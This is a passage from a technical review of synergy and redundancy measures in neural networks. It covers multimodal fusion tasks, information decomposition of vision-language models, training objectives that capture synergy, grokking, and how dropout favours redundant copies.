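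None of this changes the basic finding that networks able to do two tasks with different inputs had a higher synergy share. But the term "modality integration" is misleading if it suggests that these networks combine sight and sound to reach a conclusion.

### Tasks that require fusion

Ghosh, Béna and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear fusion is optimal for a wide class of multisensory tasks*, built tasks that require nonlinear fusion, meaning that the inputs must be combined in some way other than adding them. They trained spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses as neurons do, to report a direction (left or right) from two channels. At each time step, each channel indicates left, right or neither. One architecture had a layer of multimodal units that received both channels. The other two kept the channels separate until the output, which could only add their signals.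 One of these two had extra layers to match the depth of the first architecture.

In the classical version of the task, both channels tend to indicate the correct direction. Networks with multimodal units reached 93.4 per cent accuracy, networks without them 93.9, and deeper networks without them 93.0. The multimodal layer made no difference because the best strategy is to add up the evidence over channels and time, which the output units can do alone. Ghosh and colleagues call this strategy linear fusion.

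Their comodulation task removes that strategy. Each channel indicates left and right equally often in every trial, so it carries no information by itself. On some randomly chosen steps, both channels indicate the correct direction at once, and the network can only find the answer by noticing which direction coincides more often. Both architectures without multimodal units stayed at chance (50.4 per cent), while networks with multimodal units reached 96.0 per cent. Adding up the channels fails because "left" in both at one moment gives the same total as "left" in one now and in the other later. The network has to give a coincidence more weight than the same two signals at different times, which makes the fusion nonlinear. The task is an extended form of XOR, with the evidence spread over time.

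Between these extremes, they designed a task in which a predator has to detect whether prey is present and which way it is moving. They drew 10,000 combinations of the task's five parameters and kept the 2,836 that were neither trivially easy nor too hard. The best possible nonlinear rule was more accurate than the best possible linear one by a median of only 0.73 percentage points and a maximum of 13.7. The advantage was greatest when the prey's signals were rare but reliable. With more channels and more possible directions, the advantage rose to as much as 30 per cent.

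The optimal rule in these detection tasks needs only one bend in an otherwise linear calculation. At each moment, the network counts the number x of channels that indicate a given direction and passes it through

log(1 + b·exp(c·x)),

where b and c are constants that depend on the task. It then adds the results over time. The function stays close to zero while few channels agree and rises in a straight line after that, so isolated signals count for almost nothing. When signals are frequent, the rule becomes a plain sum. Ghosh and colleagues think this is why classical experiments on animals and people, which used frequent signals, made linear fusion look sufficient. They also found that other nonlinear functions did about as well. Anil, Goodman and Ghosh (2025), in *Fusing multisensory signals across channels and time*, went on to a task where the number of signals stays the same but they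 arrive either in many short bursts or in a few long sequences, which a rule that treats each moment separately cannot exploit.

To test causally which multimodal units mattered, Ghosh and colleagues removed units according to their additivity, which is a unit's response to both channels together divided by the sum of its responses to each alone. Removing the units with the highest additivity did the most damage when signals were rare, while removing those with the lowest did the most damage when signals were frequent. The units a network depends on therefore change with the kind of fusion its task requires.

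The decision tasks of Proca and colleagues are closer to the classical task than to comodulation. One could test the integration reading directly by training the same recurrent network on both of Ghosh and colleagues' tasks, which have similar inputs, and comparing the synergy shares. The share should be clearly higher for comodulation if synergy serves fusion, and the two shares should differ less if it serves capacity. Proca and colleagues' XOR experiments partly substitute for this test because XOR requires combining inputs within a trial, but those inputs are all of the same kind.

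### Synergy between the modalities themselves

Proca and colleagues mostly measure the synergistic information that units carry together about the next state of a layer. Researchers who build models for images, sound and text usually apply the term to whole modalities, such as an image and a question. Synergy is then the information about the answer that is available only from the two together.

Even a network with two hidden units shows that neither kind implies the other. Suppose an image carries a random bit A and a caption carries an independent random bit B.

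| | Right answer | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Synergy between modalities | Synergy between units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | A XOR B | A XOR B | A XOR B | 1 bit | 0 |
| Network 2 | A | A XOR B | B | 0 | 1 bit |

(Both kinds of synergy are measured about the answer.)

The first network's task is XOR, so it needs both modalities. But each unit already contains the finished result, so the two units' information is entirely redundant. The synergy arises at an earlier stage, where the network combines A with B, and measuring from the inputs to the units would reveal it.

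In the second network, the image alone determines the answer, so there is no synergy between the modalities. Unit 1 carries A scrambled with B, and unit 2 carries only B, so neither unit is useful alone, but together they give A. The network therefore mixes its modalities even though the task needs only one of them. These values hold under every rule that keeps the parts of the decomposition non-negative, and under Proca and colleagues' choice of target if the next layer is a single unit that outputs the answer.

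The two literatures also tend to define synergy differently. Much of the work on modalities follows the definition that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2014. Under this definition, synergy is the information the two sources actually provide about the target minus the least they could provide if they occurred together differently but each kept the same relationship to the target.

Bertschinger's rule gives the same values as MMI for XOR and AND, but the two can differ. In Williams and Beer's three-value example, MMI gives twice as much synergy as I_min, while Bertschinger's rule gives none. The target fully determines each source in that example, so no other arrangement is possible and the minimum equals the actual value, leaving no synergy. Synergy shares from the two literatures therefore cannot be compared directly.

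### Large vision-language models

In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) applied Bertschinger's definition to models that answer questions about images. Each model has an image encoder, a large language model, and a projector that translates the encoder's output into a form the language model can process. They tested 26 openly available models from 11 families, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

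The sources are the image and the text, each represented by the average of its token embeddings (the vectors the model uses for pieces of the input). The target is the model's own distribution over the answer options, so the decomposition does not use the correct answers. Xiu and colleagues ran each model three times per question: once normally, once with the text replaced by random noise of similar scale, and once with the image replaced by similar noise. If a model gave too little total probability to the options, they treated it as undecided and assigned each option equal probability. A small neural network then estimated the four parts from these distributions.

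Redundancy and information unique to the image were small almost everywhere, so the models differed mainly in synergy and in information unique to the text. The share of synergy was high on MMBench, which tests general visual reasoning, and on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture. Synergy was much lower, and information unique to the text was higher, on Reefknot, which covers relations between objects, and PMC-VQA, which covers medical images. Accuracy on these last two tests was typically 20 to 30 per cent lower.

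| Questions | Synergy share | Rank correlation of synergy with accuracy | Rank correlation of synergy with the accuracy lost when the image is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | high | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| POPE | high | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | low | 0.36 (not significant) | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | low | 0.43 | 0.40 |

On MMBench and POPE, models with more synergy were more accurate and lost more accuracy when the image was missing, which supports the view that the measure tracks real use of the image. Some older models tend to reply in free text instead of a single letter. Xiu and colleagues' scoring marks those replies as wrong, and the rule for undecided models may also leave these models with little measured information. This could somewhat strengthen the correlation between synergy and accuracy, though a few models out of 26 are unlikely to account for all of it.

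The multiple-choice format also produces synergy. When noise replaces the text, a model has no information about what the letters A to D stand for. In a worked example about a car and a window, the models gave each letter a probability of 0.25 from the image alone. Almost any question that requires the image will therefore count as synergistic, because the model also needs the text to match the image to a letter. So synergy here is closer to a measure of whether the image was needed than to comodulation in the sense of Ghosh and colleagues.

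On both easy and hard question sets, InternVL and Qwen-VL models have relatively high synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian rely more on the text. One question showed a map and asked the model to identify Massachusetts. Llama 3.2 Vision and the Qwen models answered correctly with a great deal of synergy, and Gemma 3 answered correctly with none. Gemma 3 favoured Vermont from the text alone, but the image overrode that guess. A model can therefore answer a question about a picture correctly without much synergy by this measure.

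The effect of size is less consistent. Xiu and colleagues compared small, medium and very large versions in five model families on the two high-synergy question sets. The synergy share rose in nine of the ten steps up in size, but the increase from small to medium was 36.8 points in InternVL2.5 and only 0.6 points in Qwen2-VL. The share fell by 6.3 points from the 3-billion- to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, although accuracy rose slightly. Xiu and colleagues conclude that accuracy gains go with gains in synergy more than with gains in text-only information. This fits most of the steps, but synergy and text-only information are measured as shares, so one tends to rise when the other falls. Larger versions also usually differ in more than size.

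To see when synergy appears, they retrained LLaVA-1.5 in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters and saved four checkpoints in each of its two training stages. The first stage trains only the projector. The second, visual instruction tuning, also trains the language model, using questions about images. Synergy stayed near zero throughout the first stage and rose in the second. It became the largest part of the information in the smaller version, but in the larger version information unique to the text grew more than synergy did. This is the opposite of the trend with size in the other model families, and two models are too few to tell which is the exception.

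I'd be careful with the flat first stage too, because all four parts were negligible then, not only synergy. A model that has not yet learned to answer visual questions with a letter may fall below the confidence threshold. The rule then assigns equal probabilities, which leaves no information to decompose. The rise in the second stage may therefore partly reflect the model learning the answer format.

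Xiu and colleagues also examined six of the models with the logit lens, which reads a middle layer's state as if it were the final one, and got usable results for four. Information appeared only in the middle-to-late layers. Text-only information built up until the second-to-last layer, and synergy rose sharply at the last. One small model, InternVL3-2B, lacked that final change. Xiu and colleagues describe their results as correlational, and replacing a modality with noise only approximates a model that never had it.

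### Training a network to use both modalities

If models tend to rely on one modality, the cause may be how they are trained. Contrastive learning, a common way to train on pairs of images and texts, pulls the representations of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. This rewards a network for representing the information that the two modalities share. In the XOR example above, the image and the caption share no information, so the objective doesn't reward the network for representing either bit.

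*What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?* (2024) proposes CoMM, an objective that avoids this. It makes two altered versions of the same multimodal input, fuses the modalities within each version, and maximises the mutual information between the two fused representations. The network has to preserve whatever information about the combination survives the alterations, which can include unique and synergistic information, and the image and text need not resemble each other. CoMM captured redundant, unique and synergistic information in a controlled test and achieved the best results to date on seven multimodal tasks. *SynCo* (2026) adds two loss terms to methods of this type. They act on what remains of the fused representation after removing the part that can be predicted linearly from the single modalities. The paper claims the best capture of synergy on Trifeature, a controlled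 benchmark. Its definition of synergy is loose, since the remainder can also include nonlinear functions of one modality alone.

Kontras, Gagaleska and colleagues (2026), in *SynIB*, used labelled data and first asked why ordinary training misses synergy. They built an artificial dataset in which only one modality determines the label in 45 per cent of examples, either modality is enough in another 45 per cent, and the label is the XOR of one bit from each modality in the remaining 10 per cent. A standard network reached 94.4 per cent accuracy overall but only 50.1 per cent, about chance, on the XOR examples.

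Kontras and colleagues did not find the conflict that is commonly suggested as an explanation, in which the easier examples pull the weights in directions that harm the harder ones. The XOR examples had the strongest pull on the weights, nearly independent of the pull from the others. The network fitted the XOR examples perfectly in training while its error on new ones rose, so it had memorised the few it was given without learning the rule.

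Their remedy, SynIB, follows from the idea that synergistic information disappears when either modality does. A network that relies on it should become unsure when one modality is corrupted. For two modalities, the training loss is

L = E[ −log q(y | x₁, x₂) ] + λ E[ KL( q(· | x̃₁, x₂) ‖ r ) ],

plus the same second term with x₂ corrupted instead of x₁. Here q is the network's prediction, x̃₁ is a corrupted version of x₁, r is a fixed reference distribution, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The first term rewards correct predictions from the intact inputs, and the second penalises a network that stays confident without both.

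One version of the penalty corrupts features at random. The other trains a mask to find the features that a single-modality predictor depends on, then keeps those and corrupts the rest, so any remaining confidence must come from one modality alone. On the artificial data, accuracy on new XOR examples rose from 50 per cent to 87 with random masks and 89 with learned ones, compared with 91 when the experimenters supplied the correct mask. Overall accuracy also rose, to 98.3 per cent with learned masks, so the penalty did not harm performance on examples that need only one modality.

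The gains on real data are smaller. For four benchmarks, Kontras and colleagues defined the synergy subset as the test examples that every single-modality model got wrong. The changes below compare the learned mask with the best competing method.

| Benchmark | Share of test examples in the subset | Change on the subset (points) | Change on the whole test set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 26.5% | +3.0 | +0.3 |
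| MUStARD (sarcasm) | 12.7% | +7.8 | +3.8 |
| UR-Funny (humour) | 11.6% | +3.6 | −0.9 |

The fourth, MOSI (sentiment), has only 17 examples in its subset, too few for a conclusion. Accuracy on such a subset is also an imperfect measure of synergy, because this way of choosing examples includes some that are mislabelled or just difficult. A second single-modality model trained from a different starting point would presumably get some of them right.

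They also constructed a task that certainly requires both modalities. In recordings of actors expressing emotions, they replaced the sound in some clips with sound expressing a contradictory emotion and labelled those clips "ironic". SynIB recognised the ironic clips better than the best competing method at every rate of replacement. At a rate of 0.5, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 21.7 against 17.6. Both scores are low, and on all classes together SynIB scored between 1.0 and 3.3 points below the best method.

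Kontras and colleagues note that their loss is a practical stand-in and does not compute a decomposition. They report accuracy, so their results show that networks can learn to use two modalities together more often, but not how many bits of synergy the networks gained. They also did not measure the units, so a network trained with SynIB could end up like the first network in the small example, which copies the combined answer across its last layer. Computing the pairwise synergy of the fusion layer with and without the penalty would test whether the two kinds of synergy rise together in practice.

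## How synergy changes over the course of training

Most measurements so far come from networks that had finished training. They show that networks with harder or more varied tasks end up with a higher synergy share, but not how that share changed during training. It could rise steadily, or it could peak and then fall. A few studies measured the same networks repeatedly during training, and some report a rise while others report a fall. The reason synergistic tasks are slow to learn explains part of the disagreement.

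### Why networks learn parity late

Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Learning is quick when single inputs correlate with the right answer. In a parity task no single input does, so the weights get almost no useful signal early in training.

A short calculation gives the size of that signal. Let every input be +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that the parity of several inputs is simply their product, and XOR is the product of two. Take a hidden unit that is on when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and off otherwise. At the start of training the network's outputs are close to zero, and gradient descent changes the weight from input i to this unit in proportion to

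E[ y · xᵢ · g ],

where y is the label, g is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and E is the average over examples. For an XOR label, y = x₁x₂. The weight of input 1 then gets E[x₁ · x₁ · x₂ · g], which is E[x₂ · g] because x₁ times itself is always 1. If the unit were always on, as in a purely linear network, this average would be exactly zero. The signal exists only because input 2 has some influence on whether the unit is on, and in a unit with many inputs that influence is small.

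For a unit with equal positive weights on 101 inputs, the values are as follows.

| Label | Signal for a relevant input | Signal for an irrelevant input | Examples needed before sampling error shrinks to the relevant signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR of inputs 1 and 2 | 0.040 | 0.0004 | about 300 |
| Parity of inputs 1 to 4 | 0.0004 | 0.00001 | about 3 million |

(The signals are absolute values.)

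Parity tasks are still learnable because the relevant inputs get a stronger signal than the irrelevant ones, by a factor of about 100 for XOR in this example. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of network on the parity of a few inputs hidden among many. Accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then jumped. They showed that during the flat stretch gradient descent was gradually amplifying the small difference between relevant and irrelevant weights, rather than searching at random, though this progress did not show up in the error until late.

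Riedl and Rosas express the same idea in terms of information. Unique and redundant information give the weights a strong gradient from the start, but a synergistic target gives each weight little or no gradient. A network should therefore learn what single inputs reveal before it learns what only their combinations reveal.

This is consistent with the strong pull that the XOR examples had on the weights in Kontras and colleagues' experiment. A small set of examples can produce a large gradient because the network is getting them wrong, even though the part of that gradient that points toward the XOR rule is tiny.

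The synergy discussed so far, between inputs, predicts when a network will begin to solve a task like parity, but not how its units will hold the information afterwards. A network that has learned XOR may carry the answer in a single unit, as in the earlier example of an image and a caption. If training tends toward that arrangement, synergy between units about the answer should fall as the network improves.

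### Pairs of units in a generative network

Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017), in *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, followed 100 small networks as they learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. The networks were restricted Boltzmann machines, which have a layer of visible units for the pixels and the label, and a layer of hidden units that switch on or off at random with probabilities that depend on the visible units. These networks are generative, meaning they learn how images and labels occur together, so they can produce examples as well as classify them.

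Each network had 20 hidden units. At successive points in training, Tax and colleagues took pairs of hidden units as the sources and the digit's label as the target, computed redundancy with I_min, and averaged over the pairs. They corrected for small-sample bias by subtracting the values that randomly shuffled data would give. Newer redundancy measures gave qualitatively identical results.

Tax and colleagues found that redundancy was the largest part of the information in a short early phase, before unique information overtook it as individual units specialised. Synergy rose steadily throughout, along with the total information, but it did not dominate either phase. The study therefore does not show a shift from redundancy to synergy. The paper's conclusion could give that impression because it mentions synergy alongside unique information in the later phase, but the published abstract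 describes that phase by unique information alone.

A steady rise in synergy is also less informative when total information is rising. If the information in a pair grows from 0.1 to 0.4 bits and the synergistic part from 0.05 to 0.1 bits, synergy has doubled while its share has fallen from 50 to 25 per cent.

Two other measurements fit the account of specialisation. The mutual information between hidden units rose quickly, peaked partway through training, then fell almost to zero, so the units became nearly independent. At about the same stage, the units split into two groups. Around half kept gaining information about the label, while the rest lost most of what they had, even though the network as a whole kept improving. Tax and colleagues had no firm explanation for this, but they suggest that the units may have got stuck in local minima, or that they came to contribute more in combination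 with others and less alone.

They also trained networks of 20 to 500 hidden units to convergence and measured groups of up to twelve units. The error fell from about 20 per cent in the smallest networks to about 5 per cent in the largest, but each unit in a large network carried less information about the label. For larger groups of units, the synergy share peaked in larger networks. A pairwise measure therefore captures cooperation better in a 20-unit layer than in a 500-unit layer, and it can miss much of the synergy in a wide network.

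### How many units it takes to read the answer

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, avoided the restriction to pairs by decomposing the information of a whole layer. Their measure, representational complexity, is the average number of units an observer must read at the same time to obtain a piece of information about the label:

C = (1/I) Σ Πₐ mₐ.

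The sum runs over all terms of the full decomposition. Πₐ is the amount of information in a term, mₐ is the size of the smallest group of units that provides it, and I is the total information. C is 1 if single units provide all the information and n if the information exists only in all n units together. For the XOR of two units with eight activation levels each, Ehrlich and colleagues obtain 1.89 instead of 2 because of the redundancy rule they use. For the parity of three such units, they obtain 2.83.

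For six units, the full decomposition has more than 7.8 million terms, so the researchers designed a digit classifier with three consecutive layers of only five units. They also limited each activation to eight levels, during both training and analysis, so that the mutual information between a layer and the label would be meaningful. With continuous activations, nearly every image produces its own activation pattern, so this mutual information is the same for every layer and can't be used to track learning.

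Across 20 training runs, complexity fell during training, and it was lower in each layer than in the one before. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, behaved similarly. Complexity in its last layers stayed nearly level, rising slightly, for about ten epochs (passes through the training data) and then fell close to 1. By the end, an observer could read nearly all the information from single units.

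The result isn't only an effect of the output format. The original digit classifier has one output unit per digit, which corresponds to a complexity of 1. Ehrlich and colleagues also trained a network to output the digit as a binary number, which has a complexity of 1.46. The complexity of the hidden layers rose briefly at around the tenth epoch but still ended up below that value. They found a decline again when they paired up the units in a ten-unit layer and treated each pair as one source, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the true complexity.

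Other measures only partly agree. An earlier measure that needs no full decomposition also fell early in training, but not steadily, and it showed no consistent order between layers. The number of dimensions the activations occupy rose at first and then fell.

Complexity can peak during training even when there is no general rule to learn. Ehrlich and colleagues assigned random labels to the digits, so the network could only memorise them. Complexity rose to a pronounced peak, with information spread over several units, at around epoch 200, when training accuracy began to climb. It then declined on the training images but stayed much higher on other images, which also had random labels.

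Ehrlich and colleagues criticise analyses that sample only pairs of units, including that of Tax and colleagues, for missing interactions among larger groups early in training, when complexity is high and those interactions matter most. This could reconcile the two results. Information that at first exists only in groups of four or five units adds nothing to pairwise synergy, so if training moves it into pairs, pairwise synergy rises while complexity falls. But the two studies also used different kinds of networks, and nobody has computed both measures on the same ones.

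### Measures that need no redundancy rule

The fall in complexity might depend on the particular redundancy rule that Ehrlich and colleagues chose. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, found two averages that are the same under every rule. The average degree of redundancy is the number of single units that provide a typical piece of information, and the average degree of vulnerability is the number of units whose loss would destroy it:

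r = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) / I(all units;Y)

v = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y | all other units) / I(all units;Y).

Each term in the second sum is the information lost by removing unit i. If three units are copies of the target, r is 3 and v is 0. If the target is the parity of three units, r is 0 and v is 3. If one unit carries all the information, r and v are both 1.

The choice of rule doesn't affect r or v. For the AND gate, synergy was 0.5 or 0.189 bits depending on the rule, but r is 0.622/0.811, or 0.77, and v is 1/0.811, or 1.23, under either rule. With two sources, r and v always add up to 2, so one determines the other, but this doesn't hold for three or more. For example, if any two of three units provide the information but no single unit provides any of it, r = 0 because no unit is informative alone, and v = 0 because the other two still provide all the information when one is lost.

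In the deep classifiers of Gutknecht and colleagues, vulnerability fell over training and from layer to layer, and redundancy rose from the first of the equal-sized layers to the deeper ones. This agrees with the falling complexity and removes the doubt about the redundancy rule, but it is not independent confirmation because Ehrlich, Makkeh and Wibral worked on both studies.

### Grokking

Some networks fit their training examples early, fail on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly start getting them right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". It often occurs on small arithmetic tasks, and it is a natural place to look for synergy because fitting the training examples and generalising happen far apart in time.

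In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) trained networks on addition modulo 97. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 96 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 97. With 2 in place of 97, this task is XOR. Neither number alone provides any information about the answer, since every remainder stays equally likely, but together they provide all log₂ 97, or about 6.6, bits, so the information is purely synergistic.

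Clauw and colleagues trained five networks with different random seeds in each setting. Each network had one hidden layer of 250 units and trained on 40 per cent of the 9,409 possible pairs. The researchers grouped similar units into ten clusters and computed the O-information for every combination of clusters. They took the lowest value as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy. They then rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1 and flipped the synergy curve so that higher values mean more synergy.

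They mainly varied weight decay, which discourages large weights by shrinking all weights slightly at every step. With a low weight decay of 0.1, the network generalised late, and they divided training into five phases.

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Performance on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | low | high | – |
| Emergence | rises | falls | error peaks |
| Divergence | falls | falls | small peak in error |
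| Delayed emergence | rises | rises | – |
| Decoupling | falls | rises | accuracy climbs |

Clauw and colleagues interpret the rises as the formation of a group of cooperating units that can generalise, and the final fall as the removal of interactions the network doesn't need. With a weight decay of 2, the divergence and the delayed emergence disappeared. Synergy rose once, to a peak they describe as larger, and decoupling followed immediately. The gap between memorising and generalising was shorter, and accuracy jumped more sharply.

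They also induced the change without weight decay, by multiplying the starting weights by 8 and holding the weights' overall size constant during training. Redundancy dropped quickly at first, and synergy rose rapidly somewhat later.

In all these settings synergy peaked before the network generalised, then fell as accuracy on new examples rose. Clauw and colleagues propose the peak as an early sign of grokking. Networks with a weight decay of 10 or 50 never grokked and had lower synergy. When the starting weights were left at their normal scale or multiplied by too large a factor, synergy dropped early and did not recover. These are only a handful of settings, and Clauw and colleagues call for statistical tests and more kinds of models.

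To find out whether the synergistic units cause generalisation, Clauw and colleagues extracted the most synergistic group of units during the emergence phase, set all other units to zero, and trained the group in isolation. With a weight decay of 2, this subnetwork grokked in fewer epochs than the full network. With a weight decay of 0.1, it did about as well as the full network, though its accuracy rose less suddenly, and with the enlarged starting weights it took about as long. They acknowledge that, for the networks with a clear emergence phase, the difference between this subnetwork and one made of the units left out was not large. If the leftover units can learn the task almost as well, selecting units by synergy has not identified the ones that matter.

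The measurement has several weaknesses. O-information has no target variable, so some of the synergy may be unrelated to the sum. Clustering similar units hides much of the redundancy among the original 250. The synergy and redundancy curves can rise at the same time because they come from different combinations of clusters. Rescaling removes the size and sign of the O-information, so the published curves cannot show whether the layer was ever synergistic on balance. If each run was rescaled separately, they also cannot support the claim of a larger peak.

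### Rising and falling synergy compared

Alexandra Proca's master's thesis, *Jack of All Trades, or Master of One* (2021), is an early version of the work on logic gates and the simulated arena. According to its abstract, neural networks compress synergistic and redundant information into unique information and into forms that involve fewer units, possibly because distributed representations are inefficient. Proca also suggests that networks use synergy to adapt what they have learned to a new task, drawing additional information from existing units instead of learning new unique mappings. Synergy would then grow when a task is new and shrink as the network learns it.

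| Study | Task | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and colleagues | handwritten digits | pairwise synergy rises in bits; unique information overtakes redundancy |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | digits and photographs | fewer units needed per piece of information, sometimes after an early rise |
| Gutknecht and colleagues | image classification | vulnerability to the loss of single units falls |
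| Clauw and colleagues | addition modulo 97 | synergy peaks, then falls as the network generalises |
| Proca | logic gates and arena tasks | synergy and redundancy turn into unique and lower-order information |

None of these studies supports a steady rise in synergy's share of the information. Only Tax and colleagues report a steady rise of any kind, and they measured it in bits, in networks whose total information was also growing. The other four studies report a decline at some stage, and early peaks in three of the settings suggest that synergy often builds up first. Riedl and Rosas list longer training among the things that increase synergy and early stopping among those that increase redundancy, but the studies of single networks give little support for this.

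The decline during training is compatible with the higher synergy share of networks that learned harder tasks. The decline occurs within a network, while the higher share comes from comparing finished networks, and a network with a harder task may simply have more synergy left at the end. The studies also measured information about different targets. Tax et al. and Ehrlich et al. measured information about the correct label, which training encourages a classifier to concentrate in a few units near its output. The arena experiments measured information about the next layer's activations, which need not become simpler as the network's representation of the answer does.

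If synergy is a buffer, when it is measured also matters. The agents that moved on to 3-bit XOR never mastered it, so their higher synergy share might have fallen with further training. Training agents until they solve 3-bit XOR reliably, and measuring synergy along the way, would show whether they need it permanently or only while learning.

### Is grokking a move from redundancy to synergy?

Riedl and Rosas predict that while a network memorises, its information should be mostly redundant, because gradient descent finds redundant information easily. When the network generalises, the balance should shift abruptly to synergy. They also predict that penalising dependencies among many units would delay or prevent generalisation without harming memorisation.

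They propose to test this by tracking the O-information of the hidden layer during training. The prediction holds if the O-information changes from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy, and if penalizing it delays the jump. The prediction fails if the O-information changes smoothly along with training accuracy. Riedl and Rosas consider the results of Clauw and colleagues partial support for the prediction.

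Those results do include a phase in which synergy rises and redundancy falls, but it comes before the jump in test accuracy. While test accuracy climbs, synergy falls and redundancy rises. This timing counts against the prediction as stated. The data better fit a weaker prediction, that a synergistic phase must precede generalisation. However, the scrambled-label experiment of Ehrlich and colleagues also produced a peak, in a different measure, where there was nothing to generalise.

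The existing curves can't show whether the sign changes, because Clauw and colleagues rescaled them and took the extreme values over many combinations instead of the value for the whole layer. The curves don't test the penalty either. The networks with a weight decay of 10 or 50 had less synergy and didn't grok, but weight decay that strong restricts everything a network can learn, not only combinations of units. Those runs would be evidence about the prediction only if the networks still memorised their training examples normally.

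The proposed test also could not show whether the hidden units' synergy was about the sum, because a change of sign would show only that the units had become synergistic with one another. The task requires synergy between the two inputs throughout training, whatever the hidden units do. A more direct test would use the correct remainder as the target and track r and v for the hidden layer alongside the O-information. If Riedl and Rosas are right, v should rise sharply at the jump, but it should fall if the network compresses its solution as it generalises, as the image classifiers do.

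## Dropout and the removal of units

Dropout switches off a random selection of units at every training step, so the network has to produce the right answer without them. A lesion removes units after training, when the network can no longer adjust. Synergistic information disappears when one of the units that carry it fails, while redundant information does not, so dropout should push a network toward redundancy, and lesions should do the most damage to networks that rely on synergy. Proca and colleagues tested both predictions on networks that had learned the COPY and XOR gates.

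### The origins of dropout

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout to reduce overfitting. A large network can fit a small training set in many different ways, and almost all of them do worse on new examples. Hinton and colleagues attributed this to co-adaptation, in which units that learn together on the same examples can become useful only in combination with certain other units.

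Hinton and colleagues' dropout method omits each hidden unit with probability 0.5 each time the network processes a training example, so no unit can rely on another being present. After training, all units are active, about twice as many as before, so their outgoing weights are halved. Hinton and colleagues also described dropout as an efficient way to average many models. A layer of N units has 2ᴺ subsets, and each subset is a network that shares its weights with the others. With a single hidden layer, the full network with halved weights gives exactly the geometric mean of all their predictions.

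The gains were large for the time. On the 10,000 test images of MNIST, the best published result for a standard feedforward network was 160 errors. Dropout in the hidden layers reduced this to about 130, and also dropping 20 per cent of the pixels reduced it to about 110. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, dropout cut one network's error rate from 48.6 to 42.4 per cent. The features in the first layer also became simpler and looked like pen strokes, which Hinton and colleagues took as confirmation that the units were less co-adapted. They compared dropout to sexual reproduction, which, according to one theory, evolved because it breaks up sets of genes that work only together. This favours functions that an organism can achieve in several ways, each with few genes.

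Co-adaptation resembles synergy, although the 2012 paper measured neither synergy nor redundancy. In the example from Barrett's work, one unit carries a signal mixed with noise and another carries only the noise. The second unit helps only when combined with the first, so it is co-adapted, and its contribution counts as synergy. If dropout prevents co-adaptation, synergy should fall. But redundancy need not rise, because a unit that is useful by itself may carry information that no other unit has. The reason to expect redundant copies is that information held in several units is more likely to survive dropout.

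### What survives when units go missing

Suppose a layer has to pass one bit to the next layer, dropout removes each unit independently with probability p, and the next layer can tell a removed unit from one whose value is zero. If one unit holds the bit, the bit survives with probability 1 − p. If k units hold copies, the bit is lost only when dropout removes all of them, so it survives with probability 1 − pᵏ.

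The layer could also hold the bit as an XOR. One unit carries a random bit A, another carries B, and the bit to be passed on is 1 when A and B differ. Recovering it requires both A and B. If k units carry copies of A and another k carry copies of B, at least one unit from each group must survive dropout, which has probability (1 − pᵏ)².

| How the layer holds the bit | Units used | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 |
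|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Two copies | 2 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Four copies | 4 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| XOR over two units | 2 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| XOR, each half copied twice | 4 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

(The values are the probability that the next layer can recover the bit.)

At a dropout rate of 0.5, each extra copy of a bit halves the chance of losing it. Training lowers the average error over all these random removals, so a network with units to spare does better by copying. Splitting the bit into an XOR of two units makes it more likely to be lost than storing it in one unit. Two copies of each half are safer than one unit, but two plain copies are safer still and take half as many units. Four plain copies preserve the bit with probability 0.94, and to match that the XOR code needs five copies of each half, or ten units, which is a whole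 layer in the networks of Proca and colleagues.

The assumption that the next layer can tell when a unit is missing raises the information figures for both codes, and proportionally more for the XOR code. If a unit's value is 0 or 1 and a missing unit also reads as 0, then at a dropout rate of 0.5 a single unit provides 0.31 bits on average instead of 0.5, and the XOR pair provides 0.10 bits instead of 0.25.

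Copying also reduces how much information a layer can carry, which the table does not show. Four units could instead carry four different bits. On average two of these would survive dropout, which is more information than four copies of a single bit can provide. Dropout therefore favours copies only when a layer has more units than its task needs. A layer of ten units easily meets this condition for a task with two binary inputs.

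Copying pays even in a purely linear calculation, where a missing unit simply contributes nothing. Let the prediction be Σ wᵢxᵢ, let dropout remove each term with probability p, and scale up the remaining terms by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average the same. The squared error, averaged over the random removals, is

(y − Σ wᵢxᵢ)² + p/(1 − p) · Σ wᵢ²xᵢ².

The second term is a penalty on large weights. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) describes it as a form of weight decay whose strength for each input depends on how much that input varies. If a weight is split equally among k units that carry identical values, the penalty is k times smaller than if one unit had the whole weight.

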